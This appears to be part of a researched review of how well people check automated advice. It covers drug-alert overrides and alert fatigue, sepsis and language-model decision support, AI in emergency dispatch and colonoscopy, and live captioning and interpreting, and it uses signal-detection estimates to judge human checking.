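Dwell time measures only how fast people decide. To learn whether they decide well, researchers have to review patients' records and judge each decision, as Nanji and colleagues did in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2018). Prescribers had overridden nearly three-quarters of the alerts, and 40% of the overrides were inappropriate.

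Out of every 100 alerts, prescribers rightly overrode about 44, wrongly overrode about 29 and accepted the other 27. The 29 wrong overrides are a serious failure if those alerts mattered. But the figures don't show how well prescribers told sound alerts, meaning those they should have heeded, from unsound ones, because that also depends on how many of the 27 accepted alerts were sound. The table shows three possibilities.

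| Accepted alerts that were sound | Sound alerts overridden | Unsound alerts overridden | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| 60% | 64% | 80% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 57% | 89% | 1.0 |

In the first row, valid alerts are as common among the accepted alerts as among the overridden ones, so the prescribers do no better than if they had picked at random. In the last row, they do about as well as radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second. Both rows fit the same override figures. A hospital could find out which row is closer to the truth by having its reviewers also judge a sample of accepted alerts.

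Many studies don't assess whether overrides were appropriate. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for doctors. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

### Low precision, repetition and habit

The usual explanation for high override rates is *alert fatigue*, meaning that people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that didn't matter. Only one of the 22 reviews said how to measure it, and that one used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ray and colleagues suggest looking for a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. A single override rate can't show such a fall, and doctors who had dismissed every warning since the first day would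 not count as fatigued by this test.

One reason clinicians pay little attention to warnings is that few of them are right. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Half of the alerts concerned a single combination of blood thinners. The software produced false alarms because it searched too wide a time window for drugs that might interact and ignored patient data such as heart-rhythm measurements.

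In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found no sign that people pay more attention to warnings when more of them are right. They asked 127 university students to enter 60 prescriptions for made-up patients as quickly as possible. Depending on the group, alerts interrupted 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, and either few or many of the alerts pointed to a real error. Everyone then entered the same 20 prescriptions and saw the same ten alerts, half of them relevant.

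Students who had seen few alerts earlier kept these ten open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups. The relevance of the earlier alerts made no difference to the time or the answers. Baysari and colleagues think this is because nobody told the students whether their responses were correct, so they couldn't learn how far to trust the software. Doctors rarely get such feedback either, so people may not pay much more attention to more accurate alerts until they can notice the improvement.

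The time students spent on an alert was unrelated to whether they responded correctly, and all three groups responded correctly to between 86% and 91% of the alerts. The odds of a correct response were 4.5 times higher when the student should have overridden the alert than when they should have cancelled the order. These figures imply that students overrode about 95% of the irrelevant alerts and about 19% of the relevant ones, a d′ of roughly 2.5. They leaned towards overriding, but they were clearly checking. Ten seconds was enough when the alerts were simple enough for students without medical training and everything they needed was on the screen or on a sheet of paper beside them.

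Repetition is a second possible cause. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to compare two explanations. If clinicians were overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when more arrived at once or when more were repeats. If they became desensitised, they should accept a new alert less often over the months after its introduction.

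The results supported overload as the explanation. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. Acceptance fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw had no effect. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, though Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

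Repeated reminders may make clinicians more likely to ignore them, but the link could also run the other way, because a clinician who ignores a reminder will probably see it again.

Repeated alerts can distort dismissal rates, as a Singapore hospital's warning about urinary catheters shows. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient who had had a catheter in for a long time, and it kept coming back until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for leaving it in. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) analysed 66,049 of these alerts in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*. Doctors dismissed 91% of them, 72.5% within three seconds and 13% within one. But they acted on the remaining 5,813, about three for each of the 1,874 patients. Doctors who dismissed an alert were therefore often postponing the decision, although some patients' alerts may never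 have been answered.

Doctors took 5.9 seconds on average the first time they saw the alert and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the dismissal to habit, the third possible cause, and measure a doctor's habit strength with a formula from learning theory:

new strength = old strength + rate × (latest action − old strength)

Wang and colleagues found that doctors with a stronger habit of dismissing alerts were more likely to dismiss the next one. A rise of one standard deviation in habit strength went with 64 to 81% higher odds of dismissal. This link held among doctors of every rank, although earlier research they cite found that senior doctors read only 17% of alerts and juniors 78%. Habit strength is a score that moves toward 1 when a doctor dismisses an alert and toward 0 otherwise. At a rate of 0.05, each action moves the score 5% of the way. A doctor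 who starts at 0 therefore reaches 0.40 after ten dismissals in a row and 0.95 after 60, and acting on one alert then lowers the score only to 0.91.

The formula is essentially a running average of past dismissals that gives the most weight to recent ones. A doctor with a good reason to keep dismissing the alert, perhaps because another team is responsible for the catheter, would score as highly as one acting on reflex. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't prove that habit causes the dismissals. But the fastest dismissals took less than a second, which is too short to read and weigh a clinical guideline. In those cases, the doctor at most recognised the window and remembered a decision they had already made.

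With practice, clinicians can respond to a warning faster without changing their decisions. When Duke introduced a pop-up about high blood pressure, the median response time fell from 10 seconds to 6 by the third month and stayed there. In a study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians kept accepting new reminders at about the same rate. A drop in response time alone is therefore poor evidence of fatigue.

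### Warnings from learned models

The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the best-known learned models in hospitals, did not give more precise warnings than fixed rules, although learned models could. It estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hospitals that use Epic's records software have adopted it widely. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that an independent evaluation found the model caught 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were right. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

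Low precision doesn't justify ignoring these alerts. If an alert has a 12% chance of being right, responding is worthwhile if missing a case of sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as examining a patient who doesn't have it, which is easy to believe because sepsis can be fatal.

A better excuse for closing the alerts is that the model often flagged infections doctors already suspected. It reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when it was limited to data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, the test doctors request when they suspect this kind of infection. A correct alert can add no new information, and a doctor who is already treating the patient loses nothing by closing it.

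Some hospitals temporarily mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) simulated this for the second version of a sepsis prediction model and found that, with muting, the model ranked patients hardly better than chance, probably because early false alarms muted later warnings that mattered.

A study of a language model was more encouraging. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. As the clinician filled in each patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reviewed it and marked it green, yellow or red. A red mark opened a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. They could then change the record or leave it as it was. About half of the clinicians saw the marks.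 The software hid them from the others, so the researchers could see how often problems went uncorrected without a warning.

At first, clinicians who saw the warnings and those who didn't both finished 35 to 40% of visits with a red mark still in place. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. It then made the software faster, coached the clinicians, and told each of them how often they left red marks unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among the others. Outside doctors, who didn't know which group a visit came from, found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with warnings. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4%, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

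Fewer errors don't prove that the clinicians were checking the warnings. Penda praised clinicians for clearing red marks, and those who followed the software's suggestions without checking them would also have left fewer marks. If the software was usually right, they would have made fewer errors too. By the end, the most compliant tenth of clinicians left no red marks. Yet the outside doctors found no treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a red mark for treatment, so a clinician who clears every red mark is probably following some mistaken warnings.

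Some of the benefit didn't depend on quick checking. Among clinicians who saw the warnings, the share of visits that received a red mark at the first review fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group. The clinicians who saw the warnings seem to have learned what the software would flag and avoided it before any warning appeared.

### When a quick override is competent

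Doctors can reasonably defend a three-second override by saying that they know the alert and the patient and have already decided to accept the risk. Nearly a third of the drug alerts in Ancker and colleagues' study repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Other alerts come at the wrong moment. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and being asked to update something else.

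Much of the evidence suggests that most overrides do no harm. At the teaching hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Slight and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, estimated that about 5.5 million of 57.6 million overrides in the United States in 2014 were inappropriate, or just under one in ten. Nanji and colleagues' figure of 40% is far higher. The studies covered different alerts, and the reviewers may have used different standards, since a pharmacist may let an imperfect but tolerable prescription pass.

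But a low rate of inappropriate overrides doesn't show that doctors are checking. If few alerts matter, doctors who closed every alert unread would also have a low rate. The physicians in Ancker and colleagues' study accepted about one drug alert in 500, which could be good judgement only if almost none of the alerts were worth heeding. Nurse practitioners in the same clinics accepted them over four times as often, though still less than 1% of the time. Quick dismissal is therefore defensible for alerts a doctor has already considered and for the many that should never have appeared, but not for a new and serious warning that looks like all the others.

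Feedback on mistaken dismissals is both slow and rare. Slight and colleagues estimated that inappropriate overrides led to about 196,600 adverse drug events, or roughly one for every 290 alerts dismissed. At that rate, a doctor who dismissed one alert each working day would contribute to such an event a little less than once a year.

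## Whether people improve on the AI in emergency calls and live procedures

An emergency dispatcher has to judge an AI's output with a caller on the line, and a doctor performing a colonoscopy has to do it while steering a camera through the patient's bowel. Both have less freedom to stop and think than a doctor who can leave a drug warning open. Several studies in live settings like these compared people using an AI with the AI alone.

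### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops at home, their survival often depends on the dispatcher recognising it over the phone and telling the caller how to give chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Once the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore it. If they heeded it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

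For 16 months, each alert was shown or hidden at random. Among the 654 confirmed cardiac arrests analysed, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average either way.

The software had flagged every one of these arrests, so dispatchers who saw the alerts would have recognised all 318 in their group if they had relayed every alert. They missed 22, compared with about 30 if they had missed arrests at the same rate as the group whose alerts were hidden. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after the alert, compared with 22 seconds after the hidden alert in the other group.

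Across the 169,049 calls it processed, the software caught 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. If dispatchers had heeded every alert, they would have found 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Nearly two-thirds of the false alerts would not have added a full response, because those patients got one anyway, presumably for some other emergency.

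After randomisation, Blomberg and colleagues excluded 4,588 of the 5,242 calls from the main comparison, most of them because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest. This removed the false alerts, so the comparison can't show how well dispatchers filtered them out.

The overall figures still allow a rough estimate of how well dispatchers told true alerts from false ones. The published percentages imply that dispatchers wrongly suspected an arrest in about 680 calls, although the software showed them 2,122 false alerts. So they must have rejected at least two-thirds of the false alerts, compared with 7% of the true ones, which gives a d′ of at least 1.9. But they recognised nearly as many arrests when the alerts were hidden, so they may have been listening to the caller and ignoring the screen. The trial is good evidence that dispatchers didn't simply follow the alerts, but it doesn't prove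 that they checked them.

Dispatchers had little reason to trust the alerts. More than four in five were false, and frequent false alerts typically cause alert fatigue. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software also gave no explanation for its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

The trial did not test for omission errors. It compared only calls that the software had flagged, so it doesn't show whether dispatchers became less alert when the software did not flag a call, as happened in 15% of cardiac arrests.

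### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency call handling. That trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), took place at two Swedish dispatch centres. When several low-priority patients were waiting and an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected those patients on screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the patient it rated most at risk. The dispatcher made the decision after conferring with the nurses who had assessed the patients.

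The researchers counted a decision as right if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later turned out to be worst. Dispatchers were right 62.5% of the time without the software and 68.3% with it. They would have been right 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the software, and 55.7% if they had picked patients at random.

Dispatchers chose the recommended patient 80.9% of the time when they saw the advice and 54.0% of the time when they didn't. They may have been more receptive than the Copenhagen dispatchers because they had asked for the advice. Following the advice also couldn't waste an ambulance, since one of the patients would get it either way.

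Dispatchers overrode the advice in about a fifth of cases, which lowered their overall accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. In those cases, the software's choice must therefore have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

The software also marked its suggestions red for high confidence and orange for low. Red suggestions were right 78.5% of the time and orange ones 67.4%, but dispatchers followed them almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Even if only the low-confidence cases had been left to the dispatchers, overall accuracy would have been 71.8%, no better than following the software every time.

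The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the software's advice and 202 seconds without it, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The gain in accuracy is uncertain. It was barely significant (P = .047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that filling in missing vital signs with a different set of random numbers could make the gain non-significant. They also found signs that some dispatchers had pressed the button again when the software withheld its advice. Lee and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high and had some concerns about the Copenhagen trial.

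### Two studies of polyps that seem to disagree

Most polyps that doctors find during a colonoscopy are tiny and very unlikely to be cancerous, but doctors usually remove them and send them to a laboratory. Hospitals could save money if a doctor or an AI could tell on the spot which ones are adenomas, the type that can develop into cancer.

Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 467 patients to diagnosis by AI alone or by an endoscopist who had seen the AI's diagnosis (*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*). The AI alone matched the laboratory results for 77.2% of 158 polyps, and the assisted endoscopists matched them for 72.1% of 179.

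The published P value of .86 fits a one-sided test of whether the AI was less accurate, which makes sense in a trial designed to show that it wasn't much worse. An ordinary two-sided test on the same numbers gives about .28, so the results were not as close as a P value of .86 would normally suggest. Neither value is evidence of a real difference. If each polyp counts as an independent case, the data are compatible with the AI being anywhere from 4 points less accurate to 14 points more accurate.

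The mix of polyps may also explain part of the gap. MDedge's *Autonomous AI Outperforms Humans in Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* reports that the AI identified 84.8% of adenomas and the assisted endoscopists 83.6%. The AI correctly ruled out adenoma in 64.4% of the other polyps, and the endoscopists in 63.8%. Both were better at recognising adenomas than at ruling them out. The article's other figures imply that adenomas made up about 71% of the AI's polyps but only 61% of the endoscopists', so the AI had an easier set. Even so, the endoscopists seem not to have improved on the AI diagnoses they had seen.

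The AI alone did better at one related task, deciding how soon a patient needs another colonoscopy. Its answer agreed with the laboratory-based one for 91.5% of patients, compared with 82.1% for the assisted endoscopists (P = .016). In *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, the gastroenterologist Douglas Rex doubts that the comparison was fair, because the endoscopists could also diagnose sessile serrated lesions, which neither people nor software can reliably distinguish from harmless polyps at this size.

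In a study at a hospital in Como, Italy, endoscopists who saw an AI's diagnoses were slightly more accurate than the AI alone. *White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* reports that the AI correctly classified 97.0% of adenomas but only 38.1% of other polyps, because it labelled most polyps as adenomas. The assisted endoscopists correctly classified 94.8% of adenomas and 58.9% of other polyps. Their overall accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 80.5% for the AI, a difference small enough to be chance.

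The designs explain some of the disagreement:

- In Como, the AI and the endoscopists judged nearly the same polyps, so one side couldn't have had a much easier set.
- The Como endoscopists watched each polyp for at least 30 seconds and could switch to blue light, while the AI saw it only in white light. They could therefore gather evidence that the AI didn't have.
- The Como figures count an endoscopist's verdict only when the endoscopist was highly confident, which was true of 82% of polyps. The same restriction would raise the endoscopists in Djinbachian and colleagues' trial from 72.1% to 75.5%.

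That last point could account for the whole 2.5-point advantage in overall accuracy, although the AI also skipped the polyps it couldn't classify. It is less likely to explain the rise from 38% to 59% in the share of harmless polyps cleared, so the Como endoscopists probably corrected a real weakness in the AI.

Experts seem to have done most of the correcting. With the AI's help, they were right 85.8% of the time, while non-experts were right 80.1% of the time, about the same as the AI alone. But the two groups judged different polyps, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

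How much an endoscopist can add also depends on how well the AI works in a particular hospital. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, tested GI Genius, the system used in Como, at four Danish centres. For tiny polyps in the lower bowel, it correctly identified only 33% of those that weren't adenomas, compared with 93.2% in an earlier study they cite. It was right 71% of the time, while answering "adenoma" every time would have been right 63% of the time.

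Lagström and colleagues also cite a study of another system, CAD EYE. Of the polyps judged harmless, 86.7% were in fact harmless when the system worked alone and 91.1% when endoscopists used it. An American standard for leaving such polyps in place requires 90%, so only the endoscopists using CAD EYE met it.

### How endoscopists decide which advice to trust

Neither polyp trial recorded what the endoscopists thought before they saw the AI's diagnosis. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) did record this in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. They showed 21 endoscopists the same 504 videos of polyps twice, at least two weeks apart, with the AI's diagnosis only the second time. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. Right advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 3.5, while wrong advice divided them by about 1.9.

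The AI gave no reasons, but its label could change from one frame to the next, and the endoscopists read a steady label as a sign of confidence. When they thought the AI was very confident, it was right 91% of the time, and they switched to its answer in 89% of the cases where they had first disagreed. When they thought it had very little confidence, those figures were 67% and 28%. Some may have rated the AI's confidence to match a decision they had already made, but their ratings predicted its accuracy fairly well, so this counts as checking.

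Reverberi and colleagues conclude that the endoscopists with the AI outperformed both the endoscopists without it and the AI alone. Whether they outperformed the AI alone depends on how one scores its unclear answers. The AI scored 72.9% if those count as errors and 84.9% if they are left out, compared with 80.2% for the endoscopists with the AI. The endoscopists had no time limit, so the study doesn't show whether they could read the flickering label as well during a live procedure.

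In another video study, doctors were much less able to tell good advice from bad. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed the decisions of 22 endoscopists looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. They could replay the videos as often as they liked. By the published counts, they were right 68.7% of the time alone and 74.5% with the AI, while the AI was right 85.1% of the time.

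The endoscopists ended up disagreeing with the AI in 165 of the 880 cases where it was right (19%) and in 55 of the 154 where it was wrong (36%). These rates give a d′ of about 0.5, close to the figure for advice in general. Most of the accuracy they lost came from keeping their own wrong answers. In 154 of the 165 cases where they disagreed with a correct AI, they had also been wrong without it. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 20 times.

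When Roser and colleagues asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the AI, many could say only that it hadn't felt right. The AI was correct in three-quarters of the disagreements, though such feelings can reflect real skill, as with Klein's firefighters.

### Advice that arrives after the decision

In a real emergency, the AI gets its information no earlier than people do, so they may decide before it has anything to recommend. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, using 35 clinicians and simulated cases of badly injured children. In each case, the clinician heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

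In some cases, the clinicians had no support. In others, a screen summarised the findings as the report went on, and in some of those it also gave recommendations at the end. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that 75% were right.

The odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support. With the summary alone they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a statistically significant difference. The difference between the two kinds of support wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations is better than giving the summary alone. Neither kind slowed the clinicians down.

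It is also unclear how much the recommendations themselves helped. In a third of the decisions that should have come with one, the clinician had moved on before it appeared. The recommendations also can't explain why answers that clinicians settled during the report, before any recommendation appeared, were more accurate in cases meant to include one than in cases with no support (64% against 56%).

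Clinicians who did see a recommendation rarely just repeated it. Their answer differed from it 34% of the time when it was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.44. Most had already chosen an answer and kept it, so these figures mainly reflect their own judgement of the case. Only two switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong recommendation. Twelve of the 35 said they had ignored the recommendations, some because they didn't know how the researchers had trained the system.

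### When the person added accuracy

| Study | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance priority (Spangler and colleagues) | 62.5% | 68.3% | 72.2% |
| Polyps, live (Djinbachian and colleagues) | not measured | 72.1% | 77.2% |
| Polyps, live (*White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps*) | not measured | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| Polyps, video (Reverberi and colleagues) | 76.8% | 80.2% | 72.9% to 84.9% |
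| Barrett's oesophagus, video (Roser and colleagues) | 68.7% | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| Injured children, simulated (Mastrianni and colleagues) | about 56% | 64% to 68% | 75% (set by the researchers) |

People did better with the AI than without it wherever researchers measured both. The best evidence that they improved on the AI comes from Como, where the AI had a consistent fault of calling harmless polyps adenomas. The endoscopists there also had at least half a minute to look at the polyp under a different light.

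Extra knowledge alone didn't enable people to improve on the AI. The Swedish dispatchers could ask nurses who had assessed the patients, but their overrides still made the results worse. Agarwal's radiologists had the same trouble when they combined their own reading with an AI's. Extra time wasn't enough either. The endoscopists in the Barrett's study could replay every video and still fell more than ten points short of the AI.

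Expertise has mixed effects. The Como experts appear to have improved on the AI more than their less experienced colleagues did. In Reverberi and colleagues' study, however, the AI improved non-experts' accuracy more than experts', and experts were more likely to accept its wrong advice. They mostly accepted wrong advice when the AI classified a harmless polyp as an adenoma, which is a safer mistake than the reverse.

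The Copenhagen trial doesn't fit in the table because a single accuracy figure would hide the trade-off between missed arrests and unnecessary responses. By using their own judgement instead of following every alert, the dispatchers avoided 1,519 unnecessary full emergency responses but missed 54 cardiac arrests. They improved on the software only if missing one arrest does less harm than sending about 28 unnecessary responses.

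## Live captioning and interpreting

Captioners and interpreters have to keep up with the speaker, but they have just heard the same words as the software. Unlike a doctor reading a drug alert or a programmer reading a permission request, they don't need to look for independent evidence.

### Four ways to caption live speech

Captions can reach the screen in four ways:

- **Stenography.** A trained typist uses a machine on which combinations of letters stand for the sounds of syllables, words or phrases.
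- **Respeaking.** A captioner listens to the speech and repeats it to a speech recogniser, then corrects what the recogniser gets wrong.
- **Automatic captions with live correction.** The recogniser listens to the original speaker, and one or more people fix its text as it appears.
- **Fully automatic captions.** Nobody changes the text before viewers see it.

Respeakers and live correctors check a machine's output. Stenographers don't, because they write the text themselves.

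People take longer than software to produce captions. *Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) reports that captions by respeakers and stenographers appear an average of 4 to 7 seconds after the speech in Britain and the United States, and about 10 seconds after it in Spain. Automatic captions take 2 to 3 seconds. People also shorten what they hear, by 6 or 7% in the United States and by as much as a third in Spain, partly to keep up and partly to make the captions easier to read.

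### Correcting captions as they appear

In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested whether people without captioning experience could correct automatic captions live. Sixty people, mostly computer science students, worked in groups of three on the captions of a ten-minute German science video. The text appeared word by word as the narrator spoke, and all three could edit it at once.

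The recogniser's word error rate (WER) was 9.3%. The groups reduced it to 6.2% on average, removing a third of the errors. The best group got it down to 5.2% and the worst to 7.4%.

The editors were clearly checking the software's text, because the error rate fell from 9.3% to 6.2%. Kuhn and colleagues don't report how many correct words the editors spoiled, but the more they spoiled, the more errors they must have fixed to reach that rate. If each word counts as a suggestion, any combination that gives this result implies a d′ of at least about 2.1 for a group of three. That is far above the 0.43 for advice in general, though the editors had a slightly easier task because some recognition errors are obvious nonsense.

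The participants left two-thirds of the errors in place. The recogniser made about 128 errors in 614 seconds, or about one every five seconds. Three people dividing the work perfectly would each have had about 14 seconds to notice an error, find it in the text and retype it. Fifteen participants said they had trouble following the video again after making a correction, so fixing one error may have caused them to miss the next. The study doesn't show how many of the remaining errors they noticed but had no time to fix.

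Editors also had a higher workload, averaging 44 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 13 for people who only watched the video. They answered fewer questions about the video correctly (4 on average, compared with 5.5). Of the editors who commented on how well they could follow the content, 33 said not at all, 14 said partly and 9 said they could. Many were listening and reading for errors rather than meaning, much as Bainbridge's plant operators kept their logs without taking in the readings. An editor who works this way can catch a word that doesn't match the audio but may not notice that a sentence makes no sense.

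Kuhn and colleagues also tried different ways of dividing the work. In one, the three editors heard the audio with delays of 0, 10 and 20 seconds, so each worked on a different part of the text. In another, two editors took turns and a third proofread with a 10-second delay. Average error rates ranged from 5.8% to 6.5%, and the differences were not statistically significant. With only five groups for each arrangement, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The experiment also doesn't show that extra time is useless, because a delayed editor hears the speech later but at the same speed.

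Whether viewers would notice the improvement is less certain. Twenty-five deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched the same video with captions at four levels of accuracy. They found captions with about 5% of words wrong significantly easier to understand than those with about 10% wrong. The edited captions fall between those levels, but nobody in these groups rated them.

Correcting a speech recogniser's text saves time only if the text is accurate enough. *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016) reports two studies of online workers who transcribed recordings, some of them starting from a recogniser's text. Starting from that text made them slower than typing everything themselves unless its word error rate was below about 30%. The paper also warns that transcribers may not realise when a text is too inaccurate to be worth fixing. Modern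 recognisers usually have error rates well below 30%, at least for clear speech in a widely spoken language.

### Human and automatic captions compared

Word error rate treats every word alike, so a missing "um" counts as much as a missing "not". Broadcasters and regulators in several countries therefore use the *NER model*, which weights errors by how much they mislead the viewer:

accuracy = (N − E − R) ÷ N × 100

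N is the number of words in the captions. E is the total for editing errors, such as leaving out something important, and R is the total for recognition errors. A minor error, which doesn't affect understanding, counts as 0.25. A standard error, which confuses the viewer or loses information, counts as 0.5. A serious error, which gives the viewer false but believable information, counts as 1. Leaving out a hesitation counts as 0.

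Suppose 1,000 words of captions contain 12 minor errors, 6 standard ones and 2 serious ones. Minor errors count as 0.25, standard ones as 0.5 and serious ones as 1, so the total is 8 and the accuracy is 99.2%. The usual minimum of 98% allows a total of 20 for every 1,000 words, so captions could pass with 20 serious errors and no others. At 150 words a minute, viewers would then read something false but believable every 20 seconds on average.

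*The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, by Romero-Fresco and Fresno, applies this model to about 17,000 captions made between 2018 and 2022. The table also includes a test by Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, who gave Lexi, a commercial captioning program, an exam designed to certify human captioners.

| Captions | Made by people | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| British clips, 2018 | 97.0% (respeaking) | 95.7% |
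| American clips, 2020 | 99.1% (stenography), 98.6% (respeaking) | 96.3% |
| American television, 2021 | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Canadian television, 2019 to 2021 | 98.9% | 60% of samples below 98% |
| Certification test, published in 2025 | not tested | 98.6% (English), 98.3% (Spanish) |

People were more accurate in every comparison, but their lead has narrowed. Lexi did about as well as British respeakers had a decade earlier, and slightly worse than the best recent human captioners in North America. Most of its errors were in punctuation or showing who was speaking. Its English score rose to 99.0% when the examiners ignored mistakes about who was speaking. It failed on a podcast in which four celebrities talked quickly and informally, scoring 95.3%. Software has probably improved since then.

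The average scores don't separate serious errors from smaller ones. In the 2020 American clips, automatic captions contained about 1,300 errors an hour, compared with about 440 for respeakers and 310 for stenographers. But the published percentages imply that all three had roughly a dozen serious errors, so people's advantage came from making fewer small and medium-sized ones. In the 2021 clips, people also made far fewer serious errors, about 2 compared with 18 for automatic captions.

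These comparisons are only indirect evidence about checking, because people produced most of the human captions from scratch. The respeakers' errors give some limited evidence. In 2020 they left about three recognition errors a minute in their captions, which they had either missed or had no time to fix, but the figures don't show how many they fixed. They made more errors, about four a minute, through their own editing. When they couldn't keep up, they mostly left things out. In 2018, when speakers in half of the clips exceeded 210 words a minute, respeakers omitted 39% of the words, and four-fifths of their errors came from editing.

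Some broadcasters improved automatic captions without correcting them live. The Miracle Channel, a Canadian broadcaster, reached the 98% minimum in 8 of 31 samples in 2019–20. It then had an employee compile lists of names and terms with their pronunciations, and began running the software on its own server. The following year it reached the minimum in 23 of 24 samples. The change of server may have contributed, but another broadcaster's captions also improved after it loaded local names and news scripts into its software before broadcasts. This fits the third view, that people should do their checking before they have to act.

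### What interpreters see on the screen

Simultaneous interpreters also work with automatic speech recognition (ASR), but the software helps them instead of producing the final text. Frittella (2023), in *Usability research for interpreter-centred technology*, explains that such tools display the items interpreters find hardest: names, numbers, specialised terms and acronyms. Without a tool, an interpreter has to search a glossary, write numbers down or get help from a colleague in the booth while listening and speaking.

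The time an interpreter has to check a suggestion depends on the *ear-voice span*, the lag between hearing something and saying it in the other language. It averages 2 to 3 seconds in much of the research, though Du and Muñoz Martín's *Interpreters in the loop* cites a study of 16 professionals that found an average of 4.1 seconds. If an interpreter normally speaks 3 seconds behind and a suggested number takes 2 seconds to appear, they have one second to read it and compare it with what they heard.

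Interpreters can wait a few seconds for a suggestion if they have to. Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022), in *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, asked eight students to interpret an English speech into Italian while its numbers appeared on a screen, with a delay that rose from 1 second at the start to 5 seconds at the end. The students interpreted 97 to 99% of the numbers correctly with delays of up to 3 seconds, and 93 to 95% with longer ones. They stumbled over about 6% of the numbers at 3 seconds and about a quarter at 4 seconds.

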